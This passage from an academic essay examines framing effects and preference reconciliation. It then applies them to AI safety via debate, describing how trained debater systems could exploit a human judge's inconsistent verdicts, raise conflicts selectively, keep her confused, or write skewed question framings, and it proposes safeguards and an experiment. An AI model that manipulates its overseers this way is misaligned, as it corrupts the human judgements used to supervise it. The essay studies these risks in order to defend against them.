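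Another experiment used a modified disease problem. About a fifth of participants answered the two versions differently. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated answering differently as fairly reasonable (1.3), while the rest were close to neutral (0.1). The ratings barely changed after participants read an argument for invariance and an argument for looking at a problem from several perspectives. These figures cover only the 53 per cent of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments.

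In the remaining experiment, participants read about a patient whose doctor could say either that 80 per cent are cured or that 20 per cent remain sick. Just over half thought it would be in her interest to let the doctor's wording influence her, and arguments on either side made no significant difference.

These answers fit poorly with Kahneman and Tversky's view that people wish they could avoid framing effects, but they don't refute it. Someone can think it reasonable for people to respond differently and still prefer to be consistent herself. People may also defend what they have just done. The answers do show that many people who leave a conflict alone would say that nothing needs correcting. The argument from reconciliation does not apply to them, and an adviser who counts only those who changed their choices will overestimate how many people want to be consistent.

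Sometimes a person has a good reason to leave a conflict alone. McKenzie and colleagues use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who feels bound both to leave France to fight the Nazis and to stay and support his mother. He might say no if asked whether he would abandon his mother, and no again if asked whether he would leave the fighting to others. Each answer reflects a duty he accepts, and he could make the answers agree without knowing how to rank the duties.

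Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, argues that some framing effects of this kind can be rational. He thinks a person with conflicting values should be able to see a decision from several perspectives and compare them critically. If the conflict remains, she may respond differently under different frames because each one brings out something she cares about. Bermúdez does not extend this to the disease problem, where he thinks the frame only primes a response, so his view gives little support to someone who wants to keep opposite answers about the same 600 people.

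The student has to go or stay, so he needs one answer whatever he values, as a defender of reconciliation can point out. But having to decide does not imply that he preferred one course all along.

### Whether there is a preference to uncover

Agreement between two answers is good evidence of a preference only if the person has one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Students who chose between the mug and various sums of money gave it a median value of $3.12. Others were given the mug first and asked what price they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Being told that you already own the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but as Infante and colleagues say, this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

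Perhaps a student has no exact value for the mug. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 but has no precise price at which she would be equally happy with the hat or the money. They distinguish this from indifference. If she is indifferent between *a* and *b*, any improvement to *a*, however small, should make her prefer it to *b*, whereas if she has no ranking, she may still have none after the improvement.

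The same gap appears when a choice involves two considerations and she has only a rough idea of their relative importance. Suppose she thinks a point on the first is worth between two and three points on the second. An option that scores (5, 5) is then better than one at (4, 6), because it gives up one point on the second to gain one on the first. But she has no ranking between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5), since a point on the first may be worth more or less than 2.5 on the second. If she picks (5, 5) under one description of the choice and (4, 7.5) under another, neither pick goes against anything she values.

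Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of recalling ones they already have. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who advocate nudging, similarly conclude that when cafeteria customers choose whatever is displayed most prominently, their "true 'preferences' do not formally exist" (quoted in Infante and colleagues). Yet Sunstein and Thaler also want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", by asking what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

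Some economists treat choices that break the rules of rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. Infante and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling this "preference purification". They object that it pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Nobody has described this inner agent's psychology, and economists assume the agent is rational.

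They accept that some cases are straightforward. If several energy suppliers sell the same product, a household that picks a more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake, because it wants to pay less and anyone can rank the tariffs by price. No such ranking exists for a mug, or for their other example of an apple and a Mars bar.

Hausman defends purification as a way of measuring welfare, but has serious doubts about nudges. In their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without relying on an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she arrived at them.

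Confrontation is in some ways the best case for purification, because the person reconciles her own choices and no economist has to guess what an inner agent would want. But structural rationality leaves open which attitudes she should keep, so a defender of purification must still explain why the answer she gave up was the wrong one. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts existing approaches by the assumption they use to infer what is good for people from choices that vary with context. Some assume that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context, and others assume consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to the person's own judgement. Confrontation is meant to respect both assumptions, but it can't if her considered answer depends on how the researcher ran the confrontation.

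Consistency has some value even when people have no underlying preference to uncover. Kahneman and Tversky found a pair of problems in which people who took the sure gain in one and the gamble in the other ended up with a worse combined gamble than if they had made the opposite choices. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people protect themselves from such outcomes by being "coherently arbitrary", carrying an arbitrary first answer over to later, related problems. Someone who reconciles her answers this way gains a workable policy, but the answer she stuck to may have been an accident.

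### The order in which considerations arise

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, explain how that accident could happen. In their model, a person considers a series of propositions before deciding. She has an initial disposition on each one, the judgement she would make if she considered it alone. She follows that disposition unless it conflicts with what she has already accepted, and then she accepts what her earlier judgements imply.

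In this model, a framing effect occurs only if different descriptions lead a person to consider the propositions in a different order and that order changes her decision. The order can change her decision only if her initial dispositions are "implicitly inconsistent", meaning that following all of them would eventually produce a contradiction.

Grüne-Yanoff applies this to the disease problem. A person may be disposed to accept both that the risk of saving nobody isn't worth taking and that condemning some people to certain death is unacceptable. The "saved" wording brings up the first thought and the "die" wording the second. The model's rule then determines the result if she meets the other thought.

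| Step | "Saved" first | "Die" first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved | Accepts that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death |
| 2 | Concludes that the sure programme is better | Concludes that the gamble is better |
| 3 | Sees that condemning some people to certain death would count against the sure programme, and sets the thought aside | Sees that risking that nobody is saved would count against the gamble, and sets the thought aside |
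| Final answer under both wordings | Sure programme | Gamble |

Neither person in the table ever holds contradictory beliefs, and both can give a sincere reason for their final answer. They have the same dispositions but reach opposite answers because they read the questions in a different order.

A defender can answer that confrontation should break this pattern because it shows the person both thoughts at once, so she can weigh them afresh instead of protecting whichever came first. Some people surely do this. But the students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment were not confronted, and their memory of the first answer influenced them about as much as the new wording did. Researchers have to check whether confrontation removes that influence, and few have.

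### What Savage's change of mind establishes

Savage reconciled his answers by reasoning from the ticket table to a new preference for the safe option in the second problem. He then had two opposite preferences about that problem, until the original one disappeared. Dietrich and colleagues analyse this change using the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning, in which a person calls to mind attitudes she already has and finds that a further one follows from them.

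They find nothing wrong with Savage's reasoning. He reasons directly about the options, in a way that seems right to him, rather than trying to talk himself into a preference because a rule demands it. But the reasoning ends once he has the new preference. On Broome's account, reasoning can produce a new attitude but can't remove an old one, so something else must explain why the original preference went away. Savage described the experience when writing about preferences that run in a circle. When he looked at them side by side, he found that "at least one of them is not a preference at all".

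Savage reasoned his way to his new preference, but he started from a snap reaction, his preference for the safe option on tickets 1 to 11. Dietrich and colleagues therefore reject the view that the old preference lost because it was a snap reaction, since a conclusion is no more secure than its premises. The two reactions came from different displays. The list of probabilities makes it natural to compare a 90 with an 89 per cent chance of winning nothing, which seems a small difference, while the ticket table makes it natural to compare a 1 per cent chance with none, which seems a large one.

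Savage had a reason to trust the table because his theory, like the table, describes every option by what it yields in each possible state of the world. Other people may not share that reason. Dietrich and colleagues imagine an economist guiding someone with no knowledge of decision theory through Savage's reasoning. She might agree with every step and then lose the new preference rather than the old one. Or she might give up the old preference, only for it to return as soon as she sees the probabilities listed again. Savage also still felt drawn to his old preference, but he no longer identified with it.

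His change of mind is therefore good evidence of what he prefers on reflection, but weak evidence of what anyone else does. Whether his first answer was an error also depends on what a preference is. If it is a judgement about what would be better for him, his first answer could have been false. If it is a desire, calling it an error can only mean that he doesn't endorse it. Either way, his account doesn't show that people who keep the Allais pattern have made an error.

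### Four tests for a reconciled answer

The objections suggest what to check before treating a reconciled answer as a reflective preference:

1. The person reaches the same answer whichever frame came first.
2. She gives the same answer after a delay.
3. Her answer survives the best argument on the other side.
4. Her own reasons show that she understands the choice.

**Order.** Researchers can run this test on groups by randomising which frame people see first and then confronting everyone. Suppose 70 per cent of those who saw "saved" first settle on the sure programme, against 40 per cent of those who saw "die" first. If the groups were alike, at most 40 per cent of people would settle on the sure programme whichever frame came first, and at most 30 per cent on the gamble. The final answer would therefore depend on the order for at least 30 per cent. To test one person, a researcher can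 use two problems with the same structure and present their frames in opposite orders.

Kahneman and Tversky recommended translating every version of a problem into one standard form, such as a person's total wealth instead of gains and losses. Grüne-Yanoff doubts that a neutral frame exists, and suggests presenting the information in several formats to see how robust a preference is. An answer that stays the same in every format does not depend on the researcher having found the right one.

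A follow-up session after a delay should present the choices in their original wording, without the table or explanation that led the person to change. Otherwise it can't reveal the problem Dietrich and colleagues raise, in which an old preference returns with the old frame. If the person gives the reconciled answer again, a passing mood doesn't explain it, but the answer could still be arbitrary, because an arbitrary answer can last for years once someone adopts it as a policy.

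People who have just made their choices consistent have usually heard or worked out the case for consistency. They should also hear the best case against the particular answer they settled on. If they then change it, they haven't been irrational, but the earlier answer was not yet their reflective preference. The new answer needs the same test, since there may be a good reply to the argument that changed their minds.

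This test is harder to run than the others because someone has to decide what the best argument is. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the exact wording of the arguments may affect the size and even the direction of their results. Having several people write the arguments, including some who hold the view in question, would help.

A person who says she changed her answer "to be consistent" has explained why she changed one of the two, but not why she changed that one rather than the other. She should be able to say what each option could lead to, what she gives up with her choice, and why she kept one answer and dropped the other. This comes close to what Allais called "the experimental definition of rationality". As Mongin interprets it, a rule gains support when it is endorsed by people whose considered judgements show them to be rational.

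Reasons can also mislead, because people are good at justifying a choice within the description they happened to read, as students did in LeBoeuf and Shafir's research. Their reasons should therefore address both descriptions. But the test should not require a justification for everything. Savage's account ended with his "purely personal taste" for a certain fortune, and it is hard to see what more he could have said.

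Savage and Allais would probably both have passed all four tests with opposite answers, so the tests can show that a person has a reflective preference but not that everyone has the same one.

### An answer that lasts a month and then gives way

Helen, an invented participant, reads that 90 miners are trapped underground. One rescue plan will save 30 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 90 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. She picks the sure plan. When she reads the same plans described by how many miners will die, she picks the risky one.

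The researcher shows Helen her two answers and says she can keep both. Helen says the plans are obviously the same and chooses the sure one each time, because she "won't gamble with people's lives". In the disease problem, which begins with the "die" wording, she again gives conflicting answers and again settles on the sure programme. A month later, with the order of the frames reversed in both problems, she makes the same final choices, so they pass the tests of order and delay.

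The researcher now gives her an argument for the risky plan. Nobody knows which 30 miners the sure plan will reach. If all of them are equally likely to be among the 30, each miner's chance of survival under that plan is

30 / 90 = 1/3,

and it is also one-third under the risky plan. No miner is safer under the sure plan. It makes certain only how many will live.

Helen had never thought about the choice from the position of a single miner. She had understood the numbers, but she chose the sure plan because she thought it did not gamble with anyone's life. Now she sees that it puts every miner's life at risk, so she switches to the risky plan.

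Helen's answers stayed the same for a month, but this showed only that the wording no longer affected her. It would also be hasty to record the risky plan as her reflective preference. A defender of the sure plan could argue that the miners' families live in one village, and that a two-thirds chance of losing all 90 men is worse for the village than losing 60 for certain. Helen may find this convincing and switch back, or she may decide that the miners' own chances are what matters. She may also find that she cares about both and has no view on how to weigh them. An adviser can't yet say which answer she prefers, only that she wants it to be the same under both descriptions.

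## Using confrontation in debates between AI systems before a human judge

Helen changed her mind about the miners because a researcher gave her an argument she hadn't thought of. Someone who wanted her to keep the sure plan could have given her a different argument. The same problem arises in debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a person, the judge, decides which answer to accept. Developers train both systems to win, so each will learn to use whatever arguments persuade the judge. If the judge's answers depend on wording, or break rules she accepts, the systems may use arguments about those inconsistencies to win.

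### How debate is supposed to work

People can train an AI system by judging its answers, but only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions where they can't. Two AI systems see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Once trained, a system can answer without a debate, so the judge's verdicts matter mainly for what the system learns from them.

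The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed everything relevant, but she can assess the last point in dispute. If the systems are good debaters, she can also assume that neither had a better objection, since it would have raised one.

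The theory behind the method treats the judge as a function. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge accepts a claim *q* after hearing a statement *x* for it and a reply *y*, and 0 if she rejects it. The side defending *q* can win a debate of this length if

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that some statement survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more rounds. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle far harder questions than she could answer alone (formally, any problem in the complexity class PSPACE).

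The proof assumes a judge suited to the problem. If *q* and *q*′ are two framings of the same claim and the wording influences the judge, the side defending the claim may win under *q* and lose under *q*′, no matter how well both sides play. Training would then reward opposite answers to the same question.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment that tested the effect of making debaters be consistent. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and each revealed one pixel at a time to a third program that acted as judge. When the liar could win through any wrong guess by the judge, the honest side won 74 per cent of the time with six pixels and 60 per cent with four. When the liar had to name one false digit in advance and stick to it, those figures rose to 89 and 85 per cent. Committing the liar to one digit helps because some part of the image contradicts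 it. A judge who has to reconcile her own verdicts on a question of value has no image to compare them with.

### Questions without an answer key

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell define human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Their ideal answer is the one a person would give if someone had pointed out her biases and she had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. This is close to a reflective preference, and Irving and Askell doubt, as Sugden does, that real people always have one.

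"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) expects debate to amplify whatever tendencies the judge brings to it. If she is biased but willing to adjust when someone reveals the bias, debate could produce unbiased verdicts. If she likes having her bias confirmed, the system that confirms it will win. The paper therefore calls for social scientists to test how well people judge debates, at first with human debaters because AI systems at the time could not argue in ordinary language.

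Most debate experiments use factual questions because researchers need to know the right answer to measure whether judges choose well. Irving and Askell suggest a partial way around this. For example, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 CVs to employers and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name should not have affected whether they got one.

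Description invariance can serve as the same kind of partial answer key, because if a judge gives opposite verdicts under two frames, at least one of the verdicts is unreliable. A debate about values could use that information, and an obvious way is to confront the judge with her two verdicts.

Irving and Askell also considered using debates about gambles to test whether debate reduces biases. They worried that a short expected utility calculation might prove the answer and leave a dishonest debater with nothing to say. In Allais's problems, though, the calculation proves the answer only to a judge who already accepts the independence axiom, so a debater could defend the Allais pattern at length without lying.

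### Experiments with human judges

Experiments since 2025 have tested debate on topics where judges hold mistaken or strongly opposed beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease before and after questioning two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued for opposite answers. In other sessions, which researchers call consultancy, they questioned a single copy that argued for the right answer about half the time.

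Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

| Study and method | Before | After |
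|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate followed by a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate with a weighted vote among judges | 45.8 | 65.3 |

In both studies, judges improved after a debate but not after a consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of debates and 23 per cent of consultancies. The advantage of debate was smaller among sceptical judges, who were correct 69.0 per cent of the time after a debate and 64.3 per cent after a consultancy, and this difference could be due to chance. In the later study, judges were right only 58 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with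 the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The "related question" row is the closest to a check on consistency. After some judges read a debate about one claim, Carro and colleagues asked them about another claim on the same topic to see whether a new belief carried over. For example, a person convinced that supersonic airliners flew passengers should also accept that a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. The improvement in this group was not statistically reliable. The judges never saw whether their answers were consistent.

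These are contested facts, so judges have something to check. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, though the samples were small. Judges deciding whether to gamble with 600 lives have no such evidence to rely on.

The same group had already tried debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, started with 300 questions and dropped a question if any of four AI models changed its position when the wording changed, which left 145. So the debaters had trouble with description invariance too, and the researchers avoided the problem by removing those questions. The judge was another AI model, so the study can't show how people would respond. When a debater read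 a description of a judge who probably disagreed with it, it tended to argue for the side that would suit the judge.

None of these experiments showed judges that two of their own verdicts conflicted. Such a confrontation could happen at three or more points in a debate, and debaters could exploit it differently at each.

### Letting a debater point out the conflict

A debater can point out a conflict in the judge's statements only if it knows what the judge has said. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges could tell the debaters their current beliefs between turns. An informal trial by Irving and Askell suggests why this is useful. A layperson acting as judge misunderstood a computer science question and sided with the lying debater. The honest debater failed to correct this easy mistake because they didn't know what the judge was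 thinking.

Suppose two systems debate Schelling's tax problem. One argues that the tax difference for having a child should be larger for poor households, and the other argues that it should be larger for rich ones. The judge earlier said that a child benefit should be larger for the poor and that a surcharge for childlessness should be larger for the rich. The first system tells her that the benefit and the surcharge are the same amount, and that she must therefore withdraw her answer about the surcharge.

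Everything in that speech is correct except the "must". The judge's verdicts conflict, but the conflict doesn't show which one to withdraw, and the other system could make the same speech with the verdicts reversed. If both systems make it, she learns that she needs some further reason to choose between the verdicts. If only one does, she hears what sounds like a proof and gives up whichever verdict counted against that system's case.

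In a long debate, a judge who has given twenty verdicts may have contradicted herself several times, and each side could choose to bring up only the contradictions that help it. In Carro and colleagues' moral debates, when the AI debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage with the AI judge. A system that raises a conflict in the final turn also leaves its opponent no chance to say that the judge could resolve it the other way.

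A system could even create the conflict by asking the judge early on to agree to a general rule that sounds harmless, then later showing her that her verdict breaks it. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their lottery choices to fit an absurd rule they had accepted, even without a skilled opponent urging them on. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems have out-persuaded debate champions. This bears on whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception, a question Jan Leike and colleagues raised in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

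The opponent is the main safeguard against a debater who points out a conflict between two of the judge's verdicts but hides that the judge could revise either one. The opponent can easily expose this, and Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour when the other side exposes it. It would also help to let debaters raise a conflict only while the opponent still has a turn left, and to require them to say that the judge could resolve it either way.

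There is also some evidence that debaters gain little from knowing about the judge. In part of their study, Rahman and colleagues used AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew their profiles and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. But the questions were factual, and the truth limits what a persuasive system can achieve on such questions.

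### Asking every question in both frames

The people running a debate, rather than the debaters, could put every question to the judge in two frames and show her both verdicts. Someone would have to write the two descriptions of each question. The organizers would record whether the verdicts agreed from the start, the judge reconciled conflicting verdicts, or she left the conflict unresolved. If she reconciled them, the record should include which verdict she gave up and why.

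An unresolved conflict is useful information if the designers allow for it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. In the holiday debate, a system could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. That answer would also suit a judge who has no ranking of two programmes. Irving and Askell add that when an AI system recognises that a question depends on unresolved disagreement, it can usually do nothing for now and let people deliberate further.

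But if an unresolved conflict counts as a draw, a system that expects to lose can do better by keeping the judge confused. It can remind her of the deaths whenever she leans towards the sure programme and of the survivors whenever she leans towards the gamble. Irving and colleagues see a similar risk with admissions of ignorance, since debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. The judge should therefore be able to rule against a system that confuses her without giving her a reason to think the options can't be compared.

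Whoever writes the descriptions shown to the judge can also influence the result. Two descriptions that both mention lives saved will produce matching verdicts and a false appearance of reliability. If a debater, or another copy of the same model, writes the descriptions, it may learn to write such pairs. Each debater could write one description instead, or the organisers could draw them at random from a larger set written by people who don't know which side will benefit. Telling the judge about the random draw would also address McKenzie and colleagues' objection that a speaker's wording carries information.

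Many of the conflicts in judges' choices will have little to do with framing. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment, a quarter of the students who switched options did so in the opposite direction to the one the wording predicts. If random slips are equally likely in both directions, about half of all the switches came from chance. Organisers can measure how often judges switch by chance by giving some of them the same wording twice.

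After a few rounds, a judge who knows that someone will compare her verdicts can also learn to make them match by remembering the first one. The check will then find no inconsistency, even if the first framing determined her answer.

Asking judges every question in both frames takes more of their time, which is scarce. Irving and colleagues expect developers to train a second model to predict human verdicts and use it in place of people for most debates. If the wording of a question influences the human verdicts, that model will probably learn the influence. By asking in both frames on even a small sample of debates, developers could measure the influence before training the model.

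### Testing judges before the debate

Developers could test judges before a debate instead of confronting them during it, by giving them pairs of problems that differ only in framing. They could then choose the judges whose answers don't depend on the frame, or give those judges' verdicts more weight. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. They cite work by Stanovich and West, who could partly predict this bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

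It is hard to choose a test that measures the right thing. LeBoeuf and Shafir's keen thinkers were more consistent than other students mainly because they stuck to their first answer, which the wording had influenced as much as it influenced other students' first answers. A panel of such people would look reliable, but its verdicts would depend on which wording it saw first. A debater who opened with the favourable wording would do better before this panel than before a less careful one.

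A better test would use several problems with the frames in opposite orders, so that someone who always sides with the first frame fails even though her answers match within each problem. Developers also can't rely on expertise instead of testing, since wording influenced the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment as much as it did other academics.

Any such selection also changes whose values the system learns. McKenzie and colleagues found that some people think it reasonable to respond differently to two frames, so a developer who excludes them removes a point of view as well as some careless answers. Irving and Askell warn that any filter for good judges needs careful scrutiny for this kind of bias. They add that researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether a filter works. A developer could check whether people who pass the frame test judge factual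 debates more accurately, but it would still be uncertain whether they are better judges of moral questions.

Developers may get more from pooling judges than from ranking them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with human judges, a weighted vote was right more often than a simple majority after the debate (65.3 per cent against 62.5). But the weighted vote had the same lead before the debate, and both methods gained about 19 points. Pooling reduces the effect of random errors but not of a frame that pushes every judge the same way, so the judges in a panel should see the frames in different orders.

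### When only one side receives the argument

All three uses can go wrong if only some judges are confronted. The Osnabrück experiment, in which 147 people read Savage's or Allais's argument against their own answers, lets us work out how badly.

If an organiser had given an argument only to the 60 people who broke the sure-thing principle, or only to the 87 who obeyed it, and everyone else had kept their first answers, the final counts would have been as follows.

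| Who reads an argument | People breaking the principle afterwards | Share of 147 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 41% |
| Only those who broke it (Savage's argument) | 28 | 19% |
| Only those who obeyed it (Allais's argument) | 60 + 33 = 93 | 63% |
| Both groups | 28 + 33 = 61 | 41% |

An organiser who wanted to show that people accept the principle on reflection could report that 81 per cent followed it after the procedure, while one who wanted to show the opposite could report that 63 per cent broke it. Neither would have to lie or use a bad argument.

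The first of these organisers need not be dishonest either. A developer who thinks expected utility is simply correct will naturally look for violations and offer to fix them, and will see no reason to challenge people who already obey it. An AI system trained on the resulting verdicts would learn that people favour the principle much more than they did when they first answered. Giving both groups an argument doesn't produce a neutral measurement either, but it stops the organiser from determining the result by choosing whom to confront.

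In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, a single consultant argued for one answer to a judge, on questions that had a right answer. When the consultant argued for the true answer and the judge had begun with the false one, the judge switched in 75 per cent of 83 sessions. When it argued for the false answer and the judge had begun with the true one, the judge switched in 51 per cent of 140 sessions. The researchers could tell the corrections from the mistakes because they knew the answers. On a question of value, both would look like a judge reconsidering after hearing an argument.

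Debate should reduce this danger, because the other system can reply, but only if every judge hears both arguments, whichever answer she began with. Judging by the comparison in Kruse's thesis, hearing both sides may not make judges less likely to waver, but it does prevent a debater or organiser from deciding which judges will.

### An experiment on the confrontation step

An experiment could find out whether confrontation improves verdicts or just gives debaters another way to win. Judges would first answer five questions like the disease problem in both frames, with unrelated tasks in between, and the order of the frames would be random. A week later, each judge whose answers to one of the questions conflicted would read a debate about it between a system that argues for the sure programme and a system that argues for the gamble. The researchers would randomly assign her to one of four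 versions:

1. Neither system mentions her conflicting answers.
2. The system arguing for the sure programme points out the conflict and says that she should give up her choice of the gamble.
3. The system arguing for the gamble points out the conflict and says that she should give up her choice of the sure programme.
4. The researchers show her both answers in neutral words and tell her that she may keep both. Each system then says which answer it thinks she should keep, in random order.

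The rest of the text would be identical. Judges would then answer in both frames again and give their reasons. A month later, they would answer the original questions with their original wording, along with some new ones of the same kind, and nobody would mention conflicts.

Comparing versions 2 and 3 shows whether a debater can steer judges by being the one to raise the conflict. If it can, developers should not leave the confrontation to the debaters. Comparing version 4 with version 1 at the retest shows whether the neutral confrontation has a lasting benefit. Version 1 is needed because some conflicts will disappear by chance. Within version 4, the researchers should also compare judges who originally saw "saved" first with those who saw "die" first. If their final answers still differ, the confrontation has made judges consistent, but their answers still depend on which frame they read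 first. Judges whose answers agreed from the start should also read the debates, to check whether the procedure unsettles them.

The number of judges depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 53 per cent of judges choose the sure programme when its defender raises the conflict and 36 per cent when its opponent does, a gap like the one between the two rates of switching in Osnabrück. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number needed in each group is

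*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ = 0.53, *p*₂ = 0.36 and *p̄* is their average. This gives about 133 judges per group. (The unrounded Osnabrück rates are slightly further apart and give 123.)

Each of those judges must have a conflict to discuss and must come back for the retest. In the retirement study, 86 per cent of students returned, so each group would need about 155 judges with a conflict. If 28 per cent of people give conflicting answers to any one question, as in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment, about 81 per cent will have at least one conflict among five questions, assuming that conflicts on different questions are independent. Each group then needs about 190 recruits, and the whole experiment about 770, which is only about 50 per cent more than the 507 judges in Carro and colleagues' study. The true number is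 probably higher, because some people contradict themselves repeatedly and others hardly ever.
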